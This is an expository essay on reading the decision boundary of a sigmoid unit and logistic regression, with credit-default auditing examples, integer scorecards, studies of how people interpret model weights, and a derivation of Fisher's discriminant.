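# Reading the decision boundary of a sigmoid unit, alone and in a deep network

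## What a sigmoid unit is and what makes its boundary readable

A sigmoid unit is a formula that multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds the products and a constant called the bias, and passes the total through an S-shaped function whose output lies between 0 and 1. Statisticians call the same formula logistic regression and use it to estimate the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a borrower will default on a loan. Engineers use it as a component of neural networks, which connect many such units, or similar ones, so that the outputs of some become the inputs of others.

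Logistic regression, which is a single sigmoid unit, has a reputation for being interpretable, while neural networks have a reputation as black boxes. Lipton's *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) notes that Fair Isaac, the company behind the FICO credit score, trains credit models with logistic regression and gives interpretability as a reason. Yet the arithmetic inside each unit is much the same in both cases, so it doesn't explain why a person can read a lone unit more easily.

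A sigmoid unit's decision boundary is the set of inputs at which its output equals a chosen threshold, often 0.5. The boundary separates inputs classified as "yes" from those classified as "no". We call a unit readable when a person can tell from its weights where the boundary lies, what it separates, and how the output changes with each input.

### The unit and its boundary

Write the inputs as a list of numbers x, the weights as a list w of the same length, and the bias as b. The unit first computes its pre-activation,

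z = w·x + b,

where w·x means each input times its weight, summed. It then applies the logistic function:

y = σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2024) works through an example with weights 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9, a bias of 0.5, and inputs 0.5, 0.6 and 0.1. The products of the weights and inputs are 0.10, 0.18 and 0.09. Their sum plus the bias is 0.87, and the unit's output is σ(0.87), or about 0.70. A slide in Bunescu's *Feed-Forward Neural Networks* equates this unit with the statisticians' model in its title, "Logistic Neuron = Logistic Regression".

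Other functions can replace σ. The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, runs from −1 to 1 and is a stretched and shifted logistic, since tanh(z) = 2σ(2z) − 1. Both are squashing functions, meaning that they always increase and stay within fixed limits. The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, returns z when z is positive and 0 otherwise, so it has no upper limit. Jurafsky and Martin describe tanh as almost always better than the logistic function inside a network, and ReLU as perhaps the most common choice. They explain that the logistic curve is almost flat far from zero, so a training procedure that multiplies slopes from layer to layer soon has almost no signal left. The logistic function is still used at the output because a number between 0 and 1 can serve as a probability.

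The boundary of a sigmoid unit is flat even though σ is curved. Because σ always rises, the output equals a threshold t at exactly one value of z, log(t/(1−t)), which is 0 when t is 0.5. The boundary is therefore every x for which w·x + b equals that value. It is a straight line with two inputs, a plane with three, and a hyperplane, the higher-dimensional equivalent of a plane, with more.

The textbook chapter *Linear Models for Classification* proves that the weights set the boundary's orientation. Any two points A and B on the boundary give the same z, so w·(A − B) = 0, which means that w is perpendicular to every line lying in the boundary. The bias sets the boundary's position. For a threshold of 0.5, the boundary's distance from the origin is |b|/‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the length of w. Any input lies at a signed distance of z/‖w‖ from that boundary, positive on the yes side.

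Suppose a lender uses a sigmoid unit to estimate a borrower's chance of default from the number of missed payments and the number of credit cards at their limit. The weights are 0.3 and 0.4, and the bias is −1. The length of w is 0.5, so the boundary where the default probability equals 0.5 is a line 2 units from the origin. A borrower with two missed payments and one card at its limit is on this line (0.6 + 0.4 − 1 = 0). A second card at its limit gives z = 0.4 and a default probability of about 0.60. If the lender raises the bias to −0.5, the line keeps its slope but moves to 1 unit from the origin, and more borrowers have a default probability above 0.5.

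Multiplying all three numbers by ten gives weights of 3 and 4 and a bias of −10. The line at 0.5 stays where it was, because z is zero at the same points as before, but the output for the borrower with two missed payments and two full cards rises from 0.60 to 0.98. Scaling w and b together changes how quickly the output rises as an input crosses the line, and so how close to 0 or 1 it is for inputs near the line. It also moves the boundary at every other threshold. For a lender who acts only above 0.9, the boundary moves from about 4.4 units beyond the 0.5 line to about 0.44. An auditor who knows only the line at 0.5 therefore can't tell how much risk the unit assigns to borrowers on either side of it.

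### Layers, and why the nonlinearity matters

A layer is a set of units that all take the same inputs. In a feedforward network, the simplest kind, each layer passes its outputs to the next and nothing flows back. The textbook chapter *Feedforward Neural Networks* writes such a network as a chain of functions, f(x) = fₙ(…f₂(f₁(x))), in which each function is a layer and n is the depth. The last layer is the output layer, and the earlier ones are hidden layers, made up of hidden units. The training data record whether each borrower defaulted, but not what a hidden unit should compute for that borrower.

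Each hidden unit has its own weights and bias. If the rows of a matrix W are the units' weights and the entries of a list b are their biases, the layer's output is h = σ(Wx + b), with σ applied to each entry separately.

Take the σ away and the layers melt together. If a first layer computes W₁x + b₁ and a second applies W₂ and b₂ to the result, then

W₂(W₁x + b₁) + b₂ = (W₂W₁)x + (W₂b₁ + b₂),

which is one matrix times x plus one list of constants: a single layer. The same step works again for a third layer or a hundredth. Fleuret, in *Multi-Layer Perceptrons*, calls the result an affine mapping (a weighted sum plus a constant) "with a peculiar parametrization", and Grosse, in *CSC321 Lecture 5*, tells students that deep linear networks are no more expressive than linear regression. Once a suitable nonlinear function stands between the layers, Grosse adds, networks can approximate any function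 arbitrarily well.

A small network that computes XOR shows the difference. XOR is 1 when exactly one of two binary inputs is 1. No single unit can compute it, because no straight line separates the inputs (0,1) and (1,0) from (0,0) and (1,1). Jurafsky and Martin give a solution with two hidden ReLU units. One computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂), the other computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), and the output is the first minus twice the second. The inputs (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1) then give 0, 1, 1 and 0. Without the ReLUs, the output simplifies to the linear function 2 − x₁ − x₂, which gives 2, 1, 1 and 0. Only the output at (0,0) differs, because that is the only input where a ReLU changes a pre-activation, clipping the second hidden unit's −1 to 0.

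A stack of purely linear layers with one sigmoid at the end is equivalent to a single sigmoid unit, whatever its depth, so an auditor can multiply out the matrices and read it as one. Depth alone therefore doesn't make the boundary harder to read, and any difficulty must come from the nonlinear functions between the layers.

### What "transparent" can mean

People who call a lone unit transparent may mean different things, of which Lipton distinguishes three. Simulatability applies to the whole model and means that a person could take the inputs and weights and step through every calculation in reasonable time. Decomposability applies to the parts and means that each input, weight and calculation has an intuitive explanation. Algorithmic transparency applies to training and means that there are guarantees about what the procedure will arrive at. For linear models, for example, one can prove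 that training converges to a unique solution.

A sigmoid unit doesn't automatically have the first two. If it has thousands of inputs, nobody can run it in their head, and Lipton suggests that a compact neural network may then be more transparent. If its inputs are heavily engineered, such as ratios of averages of transformed columns, the weights attach to quantities that nobody can interpret. Such inputs are common in practice because linear models often need them to match the accuracy of deep networks, which work on raw or lightly processed data.

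Experiments on people support the worry about size. In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) had participants work through models with two to five inputs by hand, with every multiplication laid out. Of the 930 whose answers counted, 64% got the right yes or no from a logistic regression and 60% from a small ReLU network, a gap too small to count as a difference. Guessing would give 50%. The researchers then changed one input slightly and asked for the new answer, without providing blanks for redoing the calculation. This time 62% were right for the logistic regression and 54% for the network, and the second figure was not distinguishable from guessing. The single unit's advantage was therefore clearer in predicting the effect of a change than in running the formula. Predicting the effect of a change is the more useful skill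 for an audit, but many participants got it wrong even with the more readable model.

The number of inputs also affects how easily people can read a model's weights. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) asked people to guess what a linear model would predict for New York apartment prices. The models were weighted sums with no sigmoid, but reading their weights is the same task. People who saw the weights of a two-input model guessed its predictions better than people who saw the weights of an eight-input model or no weights. A model of text can have an input for every word in its vocabulary. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021) tested, among other models, a linear model that weighs the words in a document. Participants could edit examples and watch the prediction and its explanation change. Their forecasts of the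 model's output on new examples were only slightly better than chance, and the explanations did not help.

Seeing the weights also doesn't guarantee that anyone spots a mistake. The apartment models added $350,000 per bathroom, so they badly overpriced an invented flat with one bedroom and three bathrooms. In the first two experiments, participants who could see the weights corrected this error less than those who could not. The effect essentially disappeared when Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues pointed out that the flat was unusual, which suggests that the display of numbers had distracted participants from noticing this themselves. All of these participants were laypeople recruited online, and a trained auditor with time and a spreadsheet would presumably do better. Still, readability in the sense used here means only that the information is in the weights, and someone has to look for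 it.

### Five conditions, and the argument they test

Where a lone sigmoid unit is readable, five things are true of it.

1. Its boundary is flat in the inputs. One direction and one offset describe all of it, so there are no pockets or corners that the auditor might have missed.
2. The inputs have known meanings. A weight of 0.3 on missed payments is a claim about borrowers that someone can dispute. The same weight on an anonymous column is only a number.
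3. The output stands for a labelled outcome. The lender's records show who defaulted, so an auditor knows what an output of 0.6 is supposed to mean and can check it against what happened.
4. Each input has the same effect on the log-odds everywhere. The log-odds are the logarithm of p/(1−p), and for a sigmoid unit whose output is a probability they equal the pre-activation z. One more missed payment adds 0.3 to them for every borrower. Lipton draws the contrast with saliency maps, which mark the pixels that most influence an image network's output: move a single pixel and the map may look very different.
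5. The data and the training objective largely fix the weights. Training the unit again on the same data should give nearly the same numbers, so the weights carry information about the data and not about the luck of one training run.

The last condition includes the word "largely" because, if two inputs are copies of each other, the unit can split the weight between them in any proportion. The weights also depend on which other inputs the model has. In Lipton's example, the association between vaccination and flu risk can be positive or negative depending on whether the model includes indicators of old age, infancy or weak immunity. Once the inputs are chosen, a single unit is easier to train than a network. Jurafsky and Martin note that logistic regression can start from weights of zero, whereas a network has to start from small random numbers and faces a harder, non-convex problem, in which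 a downhill search may not end at the best solution.

Two of the five conditions, the flat boundary and the constant effect on the log-odds, follow from the formula σ(w·x + b). The other three cannot be determined from it. The people who chose the columns and recorded the outcomes supplied the meanings of the inputs and the label on the output, and the stability of the weights depends on the training problem as a whole.

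This matters for the tempting argument that a patient enough person should be able to read a deep network one unit at a time. Jurafsky and Martin describe such a network as "like layer after layer of logistic regression classifiers". The argument is that a person can read a logistic regression, the network contains only such units and the connections between them, and every weight can be inspected.

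Explaining a whole through its parts is a reasonable approach. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) builds its account on compositionality, the principle that the meaning of a whole follows from the meanings of its parts and the way they fit together. The paper also observes that neural networks remain opaque even to people who have complete knowledge of the low-level components. These positions are compatible if knowing a component's formula is not enough to know its meaning. The paper gives reason to think so, since one can truthfully describe any component as "a mathematical function" without explaining anything. *Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI* (Tull, Lorenz and colleagues, 2024) similarly distinguishes linear models, whose parts come with interpretations, from most black-box models, in which only the inputs and outputs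 do and an individual neuron may mean nothing to an outside observer.

If that is right, the weak point of the argument is its claim that the units in a network are readable, which is carried over from units standing alone. The claim can be checked against each of the five conditions separately, because a network can lose some and keep others. This is true even of the purely linear stack with a sigmoid at the end. Multiplied out, the stack has a flat boundary, known inputs, a labelled output and constant effects, and the data determine its combined weights as firmly as those of any logistic regression. But no amount of data could determine the weights of a hidden unit, because doubling the first layer's weights and biases and halving the second layer's weights leaves every output the same.

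## Reading one sigmoid unit as a logistic regression

Training a standalone sigmoid unit on labelled outcomes is the same problem as fitting a logistic regression, so the data usually determine the unit's weights. Statisticians have interpreted logistic regressions for decades, and an auditor can use their methods and learn from their mistakes.

### Why both have the same weights

Since a sigmoid unit and a logistic regression compute the same function, they can differ only in how someone chooses w and b. Statisticians usually choose by maximum likelihood, which means taking the weights that make the recorded outcomes most probable. Write t = 1 for a borrower who defaulted, t = 0 for one who repaid, and y for the unit's output. The unit gives the recorded outcome a probability of y if the borrower defaulted and 1 − y if the borrower repaid. The likelihood is the product of these probabilities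 over all borrowers. Taking its logarithm turns the product into a sum, and reversing the sign turns the search for a maximum into a search for a minimum:

E = −Σ [t log y + (1 − t) log(1 − y)].

Engineers call E the cross-entropy. It is their standard loss for a yes-or-no output, the quantity that training makes as small as possible. The tutorial *One-Layer NN (Logistic Regression)* goes through the algebra line by line. Since E is the negative log-likelihood, the weights that minimise this loss also maximise the likelihood.

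For one borrower, the slope of E with respect to y is (y − t)/(y(1 − y)), and the slope of σ is y(1 − y). As the lecture slides *Linear Classification Methods* point out, the factor y(1 − y) cancels when we multiply the two slopes using the chain rule. Summed over borrowers, the slope of E is Σ(y − t)x for the weights and Σ(y − t) for the bias.

At the minimum both sums are zero, so an auditor can quickly check the weights. The predicted default probabilities for the borrowers in the training data must add up to the number who defaulted. For a yes-or-no input, such as owning a home, the same must hold among homeowners alone. If the totals don't match, the weights did not come from an ordinary logistic regression on those data.

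There is also at most one minimum to find, provided that no input is an exact combination of the others. Treat the bias as the weight on an extra input that always equals 1. If the weights move in a direction v, the curvature of E along that direction is

Σ y(1 − y)(v·x)².

No term is negative, and because y never reaches 0 or 1, the sum is zero only if v·x is zero for every borrower, which happens when the inputs duplicate one another. Otherwise E is strictly convex, or bowl-shaped, and a downhill search that reaches the bottom gets the same weights from any starting point. *Linear Models for Classification* gives this proof in matrix form. The data fix the weights less firmly in directions where E has little curvature, because quite different weights fit almost equally well there.

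The loss has no minimum, however, when a boundary separates the classes perfectly. Suppose every borrower with up to two late payments repaid and every borrower with three or more defaulted. A boundary at 2.5 late payments then separates the classes, and making the curve steeper always lowers the loss. With a weight of 2, a borrower half a payment from the boundary contributes 0.31 to the loss. With a weight of 20, the contribution is about 0.00005. The weight therefore grows until the software stops training, and its reported value depends on when that happens. According to *Linear Models for Classification*, this can happen however many data points there are, and many boundaries may separate the classes equally well, so the one that training finds depends on the algorithm and its starting point. A weight of 20 would mean that one late payment multiplies the odds of default by 485 million.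 An auditor who sees a figure like that should first suspect that the data are separable.

Training with a different loss gives different weights. One shortcut is to fit a straight line to the labels 0 and 1 by minimising the squared error (least squares). The line can give 1.5 for an obvious defaulter, and squared error penalises this as if it were a mistake, so training may shift the boundary to reduce the penalty. A sigmoid can't output 1.5, but with squared error the factor y(1 − y) no longer cancels from its gradient. When a borrower to whom the unit gave a 1% risk defaults, the gradient with respect to the pre-activation has size 0.99 under cross-entropy but only about 0.02 under squared error, so the worst mistakes have little effect on training. Squared error is also not convex for a sigmoid unit.

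A penalty on large weights keeps them finite even when the data are separable. Training then minimises E plus a chosen multiple of the squared length of w, which also shrinks the weights towards zero. The amount of shrinkage depends on the units of measurement, because a weight per month is a twelfth of the same weight per year and so is penalised much less. Scikit-learn, a popular Python library, applies such a penalty by default, so an auditor should ask for the training settings along with the weights.

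### The audit step by step

Suppose the lender hands over a unit that estimates the probability of default, with

z = −1 + 0.7 × (late payments) − 0.2 × (years of credit history).

The auditor first puts the inputs in comparable units, because a weight of 0.7 per late payment can't be compared directly with a weight of −0.2 per year of credit history. A common way to do this is to multiply each weight by its input's standard deviation, which measures how much borrowers differ on that input. If the standard deviations are one payment and eight years, the results are 0.7 and −1.6, so the log-odds vary more with credit history than with late payments among this lender's borrowers. The ranking could reverse for another lender using the same unit if its borrowers differed more in late payments or less in credit history.

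Next comes the boundary. Setting z to zero and solving gives

late payments = 1.43 + 0.29 × (years of credit history).

A borrower with four years of history crosses this line at 2.57 late payments, which in practice means the third. The ratio of the weights is 0.7/0.2 = 3.5, so at every threshold it takes three and a half more years of history to offset one more late payment. A credit officer can judge whether that is reasonable without knowing any statistics.

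The third step is to convert the weights into odds ratios. Each late payment adds 0.7 to z, the log-odds, so it multiplies the odds of default, p/(1 − p), by e^0.7, or 2.01. Each year of history multiplies them by e^(−0.2), or 0.82. A borrower with three late payments and four years of history has z = −1 + 2.1 − 0.8 = 0.3, a default probability of 0.574 and odds of 1.35. A fourth late payment raises z to 1.0, the probability to 0.731 and the odds to 2.72.

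The odds ratio is the same for everyone, but the change in probability isn't. Calculus gives its approximate size as w·p(1 − p), which is largest when p is 0.5. There it equals w/4, so no borrower's probability can rise by more than 0.175 with one more late payment. The approximation is good for small changes, but a whole late payment is large enough for the bend in the curve to matter:

| Borrower | Probability now | After one more late payment | Actual change | w·p(1 − p) |
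|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 late payments, 20 years | 0.007 | 0.013 | 0.007 | 0.005 |
| 1 late payment, 4 years | 0.250 | 0.401 | 0.152 | 0.131 |
| 3 late payments, 4 years | 0.574 | 0.731 | 0.157 | 0.171 |
| 6 late payments, 4 years | 0.917 | 0.957 | 0.040 | 0.053 |

Last, the auditor chooses the threshold, which depends on the costs of the two possible mistakes. Suppose a default costs the lender four times what a good loan earns. Lending to someone with default probability p then has an expected loss of 4p, while refusing gives up an expected gain of 1 − p. Refusing is better when 4p > 1 − p, or p > 0.2. A threshold of 0.5 would be right only if both mistakes cost the same.

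At 0.2 the log-odds are log(0.2/0.8) = −1.39, so the boundary becomes

late payments = −0.55 + 0.29 × (years of credit history).

The line has the same slope as before and lies about two late payments lower. The lender now refuses a borrower with four years of history after one late payment instead of three. It also refuses someone with no credit history, even with no late payments, until they have nearly two years of history. The lender's management or a regulator may care about this finding most.

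A threshold chosen from costs is right only if an output of 0.2 corresponds to a 20% default rate. It won't if the lender trained the unit on equal numbers of defaulters and repayers when only 10% of applicants default, because the predicted odds of default are then nine times too high. Subtracting log 9, about 2.2, from the bias corrects this without changing the weights, and lowers the output for the borrower at 0.574 to 0.13.

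### Scorecards and integer scores

Lenders often turn a unit like this into a scorecard, a table of points that a clerk can add up. In one convention, 20 points double the odds. Doubling the odds adds log 2, or 0.693, to z, so one unit of z equals 20/0.693 = 28.9 points. A late payment then adds about 20 points, each year of history subtracts about 6, and the bias of −1 becomes −29.

The borrower with three late payments and four years of history has 60 − 24 = 36 points, which is above 29, the cut-off for a probability of 0.5. We can find the cut-off for 0.2 without logarithms. A probability of 0.2 means odds of 1 to 4, which is two halvings below even odds, so the cut-off falls by 40 points to −11. Lenders usually reverse the signs and add a constant, so that a high score means a safe borrower.

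A year of credit history is worth 5.8 points before rounding, so after 20 years the rounding error adds up to nearly 5 points, or about 17% in the odds. Coarser rounding can cause much larger errors. For example, rounding the original weights to the nearest whole number gives 1 and 0, which removes credit history from the model.

This is why some methods learn whole-number weights directly. According to *Learning an Interpretable Risk Scoring System for Maximizing Decision Net Benefit* (2026), such scores are used particularly in healthcare and criminal justice, and its own method follows two by Ustun and Rudin. The first, SLIM, finds small integer weights that minimise the number of misclassified cases. The second, RiskSLIM, minimises the logistic loss instead, so its scores still correspond to probabilities. As *Buffered AUC maximization for scoring systems via mixed-integer optimization*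 (2026) describes it, RiskSLIM minimises the loss plus a penalty for each non-zero weight, and each weight must be a whole number between −M and M. The loss is still bowl-shaped, but the solver can only choose points on a grid. With ten inputs and weights from −5 to 5, there are about 26 billion combinations.

Methods of this kind typically need yes-or-no inputs, as *Automatic Construction of Clinical Scoring Systems with LLM Agents* (2026) notes, so someone first has to turn "late payments" into questions such as "two or more late payments?". The score is still a weighted sum of the answers, but the boundary has steps when plotted against the original inputs, so one more late payment may leave the score unchanged or change it a lot. The score stays readable because an auditor can look up every step in the table.

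Current papers differ mainly on what a good score should optimise. *Buffered AUC maximization* optimises ranking. It approximates AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, while limiting the number of questions in the score. *Learning an Interpretable Risk Scoring System* builds the lender's cost calculation into training by optimising net benefit, which adds correct alarms and subtracts false ones weighted by the odds of the threshold. At a threshold of 0.2, a false alarm subtracts a quarter of what a correct one adds.

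Hospitals often want risk categories such as low, medium and high. *Joint Score-Threshold Optimization for Interpretable Risk Assessment* (2025) learns the cut-offs between categories together with the integer weights. Its loss can penalize some misclassifications more than others, and the method enforces a minimum gap between cut-offs to stop the solver from returning degenerate categories.

Other researchers try to make scores shorter. In *Gradient Boosted Risk Scores*, Georgantas and Richiardi (2026) build them with gradient boosting, which adds simple rules one after another, each correcting the errors that remain. Across twelve datasets, the scores predicted competitively with existing methods. Compared with AutoScore, an established tool that starts from regression, they needed on average 60% fewer rules for classification and 16% fewer for predicting the time until an event. *Automatic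 Construction* criticizes AutoScore for a related problem, that its point totals can grow too large for a clinician to remember at the bedside.

### How readings by hand go wrong

The most common mistake is probably to read an odds ratio as a ratio of probabilities. In the lender's model, each late payment doubles the odds of default, but it raises the probability for the borrower at 0.574 to 0.731, which is only 1.27 times as high. "Twice as likely to default" is roughly right only when the risk is small, as it is for the borrower with 20 years of history.

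Specialists also have trouble with this. In *Are Logistic Models Really Interpretable?*, Dervovic, Lécué and colleagues (2024) give the example of Alice and Bob, who learn that one more unit of some input multiplies their odds by 5. Alice's risk rises from 0.10 to 0.357 and Bob's from 0.25 to about 0.625, so the same weight puts Bob above a threshold of 0.5 but leaves Alice below it. They also surveyed AI researchers and practitioners at their own firm, JP Morgan, and analysed 36 responses. Respondents saw the weights of small two-input models and an example input with its output, and had to say whether the output would rise or fall when one input changed, and by roughly how much.

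For comparison, respondents answered the same questions about a linearised version of each model, which replaces the sigmoid with a straight line cut off at 0 and 1:

y ≈ 0.5 + z/5.2.

Respondents judged the direction of change slightly better with the straight line than with the logistic version. For the size of the change, their success rate was 23 to 50 percentage points higher with the straight line (95% confidence interval). With the logistic version, they most often chose "don't know". The test was hard because nobody told them what kind of model the weights belonged to, and an auditor who knows the formula and has a calculator can get the right answer. But the survey does show that publishing a list of weights doesn't convey the change in probability, even to people who build models for a living.

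The straight line would make the lender's unit easier to explain, since each late payment would add 0.135 to the probability. Dervovic and colleagues found that using it lowered AUC by at most 0.003 for the three types of model they converted, including a two-layer credit model. But the line turns every probability below about 0.07 into 0 and every one above about 0.93 into 1. On loan data from Lending Club, this happened to about 80% of the predictions of some models. If most of a lender's customers have a default risk of a few per cent, they would all be given a probability of 0, and the lender could not rank them by risk as it needs to.

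Correlated inputs can also lead readers to misinterpret weights. The eight-input apartment model in the experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had a negative weight on the total number of rooms, and the researchers suspected that some participants took this for an error. But a weight describes how the prediction changes when all the other inputs stay fixed. Of two apartments with the same floor area, bedrooms and bathrooms, the one with more rooms has smaller rooms, so it could reasonably have a lower price. An input can even get a nonzero weight only because it cancels noise in another input; statisticians call such an input a suppressor. When inputs overlap heavily, the bowl-shaped loss is also nearly flat in some directions, so individual weights may vary a lot from one sample to the next while the predictions barely change.

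Adding an input can change another input's weight even when the two are independent. Suppose half of all borrowers have secure jobs, and late payments are equally common among those with and without them. A late payment raises the probability of default from 0.1 to 0.5 for borrowers with secure jobs and from 0.5 to 0.9 for the rest. The odds ratio is 9 in each group, so a unit with job security as an input gives late payment a weight of log 9, or 2.20. Without that input, the probability of default averages 0.3 for borrowers with no late payment and 0.7 for those with one, so the odds ratio falls to 5.4 and the weight to 1.69.

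Both weights are correct. The larger one applies when comparing borrowers with the same kind of job, and the smaller one when comparing borrowers in general. They differ, even though the probability rises by 0.4 both in each group and overall, because odds don't average the way probabilities do. An auditor who sees a weight change after an input is added therefore can't conclude that the two inputs are related, and shouldn't compare weights between units with different inputs.

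Finally, the weights describe associations that may not be causal. The odds ratio of 2 compares borrowers who already differ by one late payment, so it doesn't show that forgiving a late payment would halve anyone's odds of default. If borrowers pay late because they have lost their jobs, deleting a late payment from the record lowers the unit's output but doesn't change the risk. An auditor can work out from the weights alone how the output would respond to a changed record, but needs an experiment or a causal argument from outside the model to learn how the borrower would respond.

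### Whether people use what they can read

The apartment-price experiments are the most thorough test of what people do with visible weights. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues ran four of them, with 3,800 participants and hypotheses registered in advance. The first divided 1,250 American online workers into five groups. Four groups had help from a model with either two or eight inputs, and its weights were either shown or hidden. The fifth group had no model. The two-input model added $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot, then subtracted $260,000. All participants saw the same apartments, and everyone with a model saw the same rounded predictions for the ordinary ones, so only the model's presentation differed between those groups.

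After ten practice apartments, participants with a model went through twelve more. For each, they guessed the model's prediction, saw it, and then gave their own estimate of the price. Those who saw the two-input weights were the best at guessing the model's predictions, but they followed them no more closely than people who had the eight-input black box (p = 0.5). This matters because participants would on average have done better to copy the model's predictions than to adjust them. Participants still priced ordinary apartments more accurately with a model than without one.

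The model priced the last two apartments far too high. The first was a real flat with one bedroom and two bathrooms that had sold for $649,000, but the two-input model predicted $1.19 million. People without a model came closer to the true price than people with one, and those who saw the model's weights did worse than those who saw a black box. People who saw the weights also did significantly worse on the second, an invented flat with three bathrooms that the model priced at about $1.5 million (p = 0.003). A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices divided by ten, gave similar results.

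In the third experiment, 999 participants estimated all the prices before they saw the model, and then revised their estimates. This time, showing the weights did no detectable harm. This suggested that the earlier harm might have come from anchoring instead of distraction. In the earlier experiments, participants had made their final estimate with their guess at the model's output still on the screen, and those who understood the model best had guessed highest.

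The fourth experiment, with 800 people, dropped the guessing step, which removed that anchor. Showing the weights still did harm unless a message in red pointed out the unusual flat, which makes distraction the more likely explanation. The advice for an auditor is to look at the case, and preferably write down an estimate, before looking at the model.

The researchers themselves used the weights to design the invented flats. They could see from the weights that the model would overvalue extra bathrooms, and they write that such cases would have been harder to find with a black box.

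People may find a weighted sum harder to read than a decision tree, which asks one yes-or-no question after another and takes less arithmetic to follow. In the study by Slack and colleagues, 77% got the right answer from a decision tree, against 64% from logistic regression. With the tree, 64% correctly answered both the original question and a follow-up with a changed input, against 46% with the regression.

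How a model is displayed also affects how much people trust it. In *What do we even know about interpretability?*, Skirzynski, Ustun and Glassman showed people the same model either as a points score or as a set of logical rules, where meeting any one rule gave a "yes". People relied more on the points score, and their errors with it were more serious. When the researchers replaced the whole-number points with decimals, which made the score look more complicated, people behaved much as they did with the rules.

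## Checking the boundary against Fisher's discriminant

An auditor can check a unit's weights by calculating the boundary separately from the average and spread of the inputs in each class. The method goes back to Fisher (1936), *The use of multiple measurements in taxonomic problems*. To separate two species of iris, Fisher looked for the weighted sum of flower measurements that makes the difference between the species' averages largest compared with the standard deviation within a species. *Fisher's Pioneering work on Discriminant Analysis and its Impact on AI* (Mardia, 2023) describes his data, which were the lengths and widths of the sepals and petals of 50 plants from each of three species.

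Mardia points out that this problem needs no assumption about the shape of the distributions. Fisher assumed that the measurements were nearly normal (bell-shaped) only later, when he worked out how often the sum would misclassify a plant and tested a hypothesis about the genetic relationship between the three species. When Mardia tested the iris data for normality, none of the three species departed significantly from it.

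### The direction that separates best

Let m₁ be the list of average inputs among the lender's defaulters, m₀ the same list for repayers, and d the difference m₁ − m₀. Let S be the within-class covariance matrix. Its diagonal entries are the variances of the inputs among borrowers with the same outcome, and its other entries are the covariances, which measure how far two inputs rise and fall together. For any weights w, the two classes' average scores differ by w·d, and the variance of the score within a class is wᵀSw, where the T turns a column of numbers into a row. Fisher's criterion, squared for convenience, is

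J(w) = (w·d)² / (wᵀSw).

It's tempting to choose w = d, which points straight from one average to the other. That ignores the spread, and *Linear Models for Classification* shows two classes that are well apart in the plane but overlap considerably along the line joining their means. To find the best w, set the slope of J to zero, which gives

(wᵀSw)(w·d) d = (w·d)² Sw.

The brackets are single numbers, so Sw must point along d. The length of w doesn't matter, because doubling w multiplies the top and bottom of J by four. The solution is therefore

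w ∝ S⁻¹d.

The slides *Linear Classification Methods* give an intuitive reason for the inverse covariance. Suppose we stretch and squeeze the input space until each class is a round cloud. No direction is then noisier than any other, so the best weight vector is the difference between the transformed means. In terms of the original inputs, this vector is S⁻¹d.

### Why two Gaussian classes give a sigmoid

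Fisher's criterion sets the boundary's orientation but not its position or how steeply the probability rises across it. Finding these requires a model of the data. Suppose the inputs in each class follow a Gaussian distribution, the bell curve extended to several inputs, and the two classes share the covariance matrix S. The density of each class is then proportional to exp(−½(x − m)ᵀS⁻¹(x − m)), where m is the class mean, m₁ or m₀.

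Write f₁ and f₀ for the two densities and π₁ and π₀ for the shares of defaulters and repayers. Bayes' rule gives the probability that a borrower with inputs x defaults:

p = π₁f₁(x) / (π₁f₁(x) + π₀f₀(x)).

Dividing the top and bottom by π₁f₁(x) turns this into 1/(1 + e^(−z)), where z = log(f₁(x)/f₀(x)) + log(π₁/π₀). So far this is only a rearrangement and would hold for any two densities. Fleuret, in *Probabilistic view of a linear classifier*, then puts in the Gaussians:

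z = −½(x − m₁)ᵀS⁻¹(x − m₁) + ½(x − m₀)ᵀS⁻¹(x − m₀) + log(π₁/π₀).

Multiplied out, both products contain the term ½xᵀS⁻¹x, but with opposite signs, so it cancels. What remains is w·x + b, with

w = S⁻¹(m₁ − m₀),

b = ½(m₀ᵀS⁻¹m₀ − m₁ᵀS⁻¹m₁) + log(π₁/π₀).

The exact probability of default is therefore the output of a sigmoid unit whose weights lie along the Fisher direction. The class shares affect only the bias b, so a lender who trained on equal numbers of defaulters and repayers can correct the unit by changing b alone.

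If the classes have different covariance matrices, S₁ and S₀, the squared terms no longer cancel. The score keeps the term ½xᵀ(S₀⁻¹ − S₁⁻¹)x, and the boundary is a quadratic curve such as an ellipse or a hyperbola. For example, suppose the classes are equally common and a single input averages 0 in both, but its standard deviation is 1 among repayers and 2 among defaulters. Then z = 3x²/8 − log 2, which is zero at x = ±1.36, and default is more likely when x is below −1.36 or above 1.36. A single unit can't produce this boundary from x alone, but it can if x² is also an input.

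### A worked example

Suppose the lender uses two inputs, a borrower's credit-card balance and monthly card spending, each measured in standard deviations from the average repayer. The class means are (0,0) for repayers and (1,0) for defaulters, so defaulters have a higher balance on average but spend the same. Within each class, both inputs have a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.8 because people who spend more have more purchases waiting on their bill. Half the borrowers in the data defaulted.

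The matrix S has rows (1, 0.8) and (0.8, 1). Its determinant is 1 − 0.64 = 0.36, so its inverse has rows (2.78, −2.22) and (−2.22, 2.78). Multiplying the inverse by d = (1,0) picks out the first column:

w = (2.78, −2.22).

Since m₀ is zero and the classes are equally common, the bias is −½ × 2.78 = −1.39. Setting z to zero gives the boundary

balance = 0.5 + 0.8 × spending.

If the lender had only the balance, the best cut-off would be 0.5, halfway between the class means and half a standard deviation from each, and 31% of borrowers would fall on the wrong side. With both inputs, the unit in effect compares balance − 0.8 × spending with 0.5. Within a class, 0.8 × spending is the best guess at how far a borrower's balance differs from the class average. Subtracting it removes the part of the balance that ordinary purchases account for, which reduces the variance from 1 to 0.36 and the standard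 deviation to 0.6. The class means are still 1 apart, so each is now 0.5/0.6 = 0.83 standard deviations from the cut-off, and the error falls to 20%.

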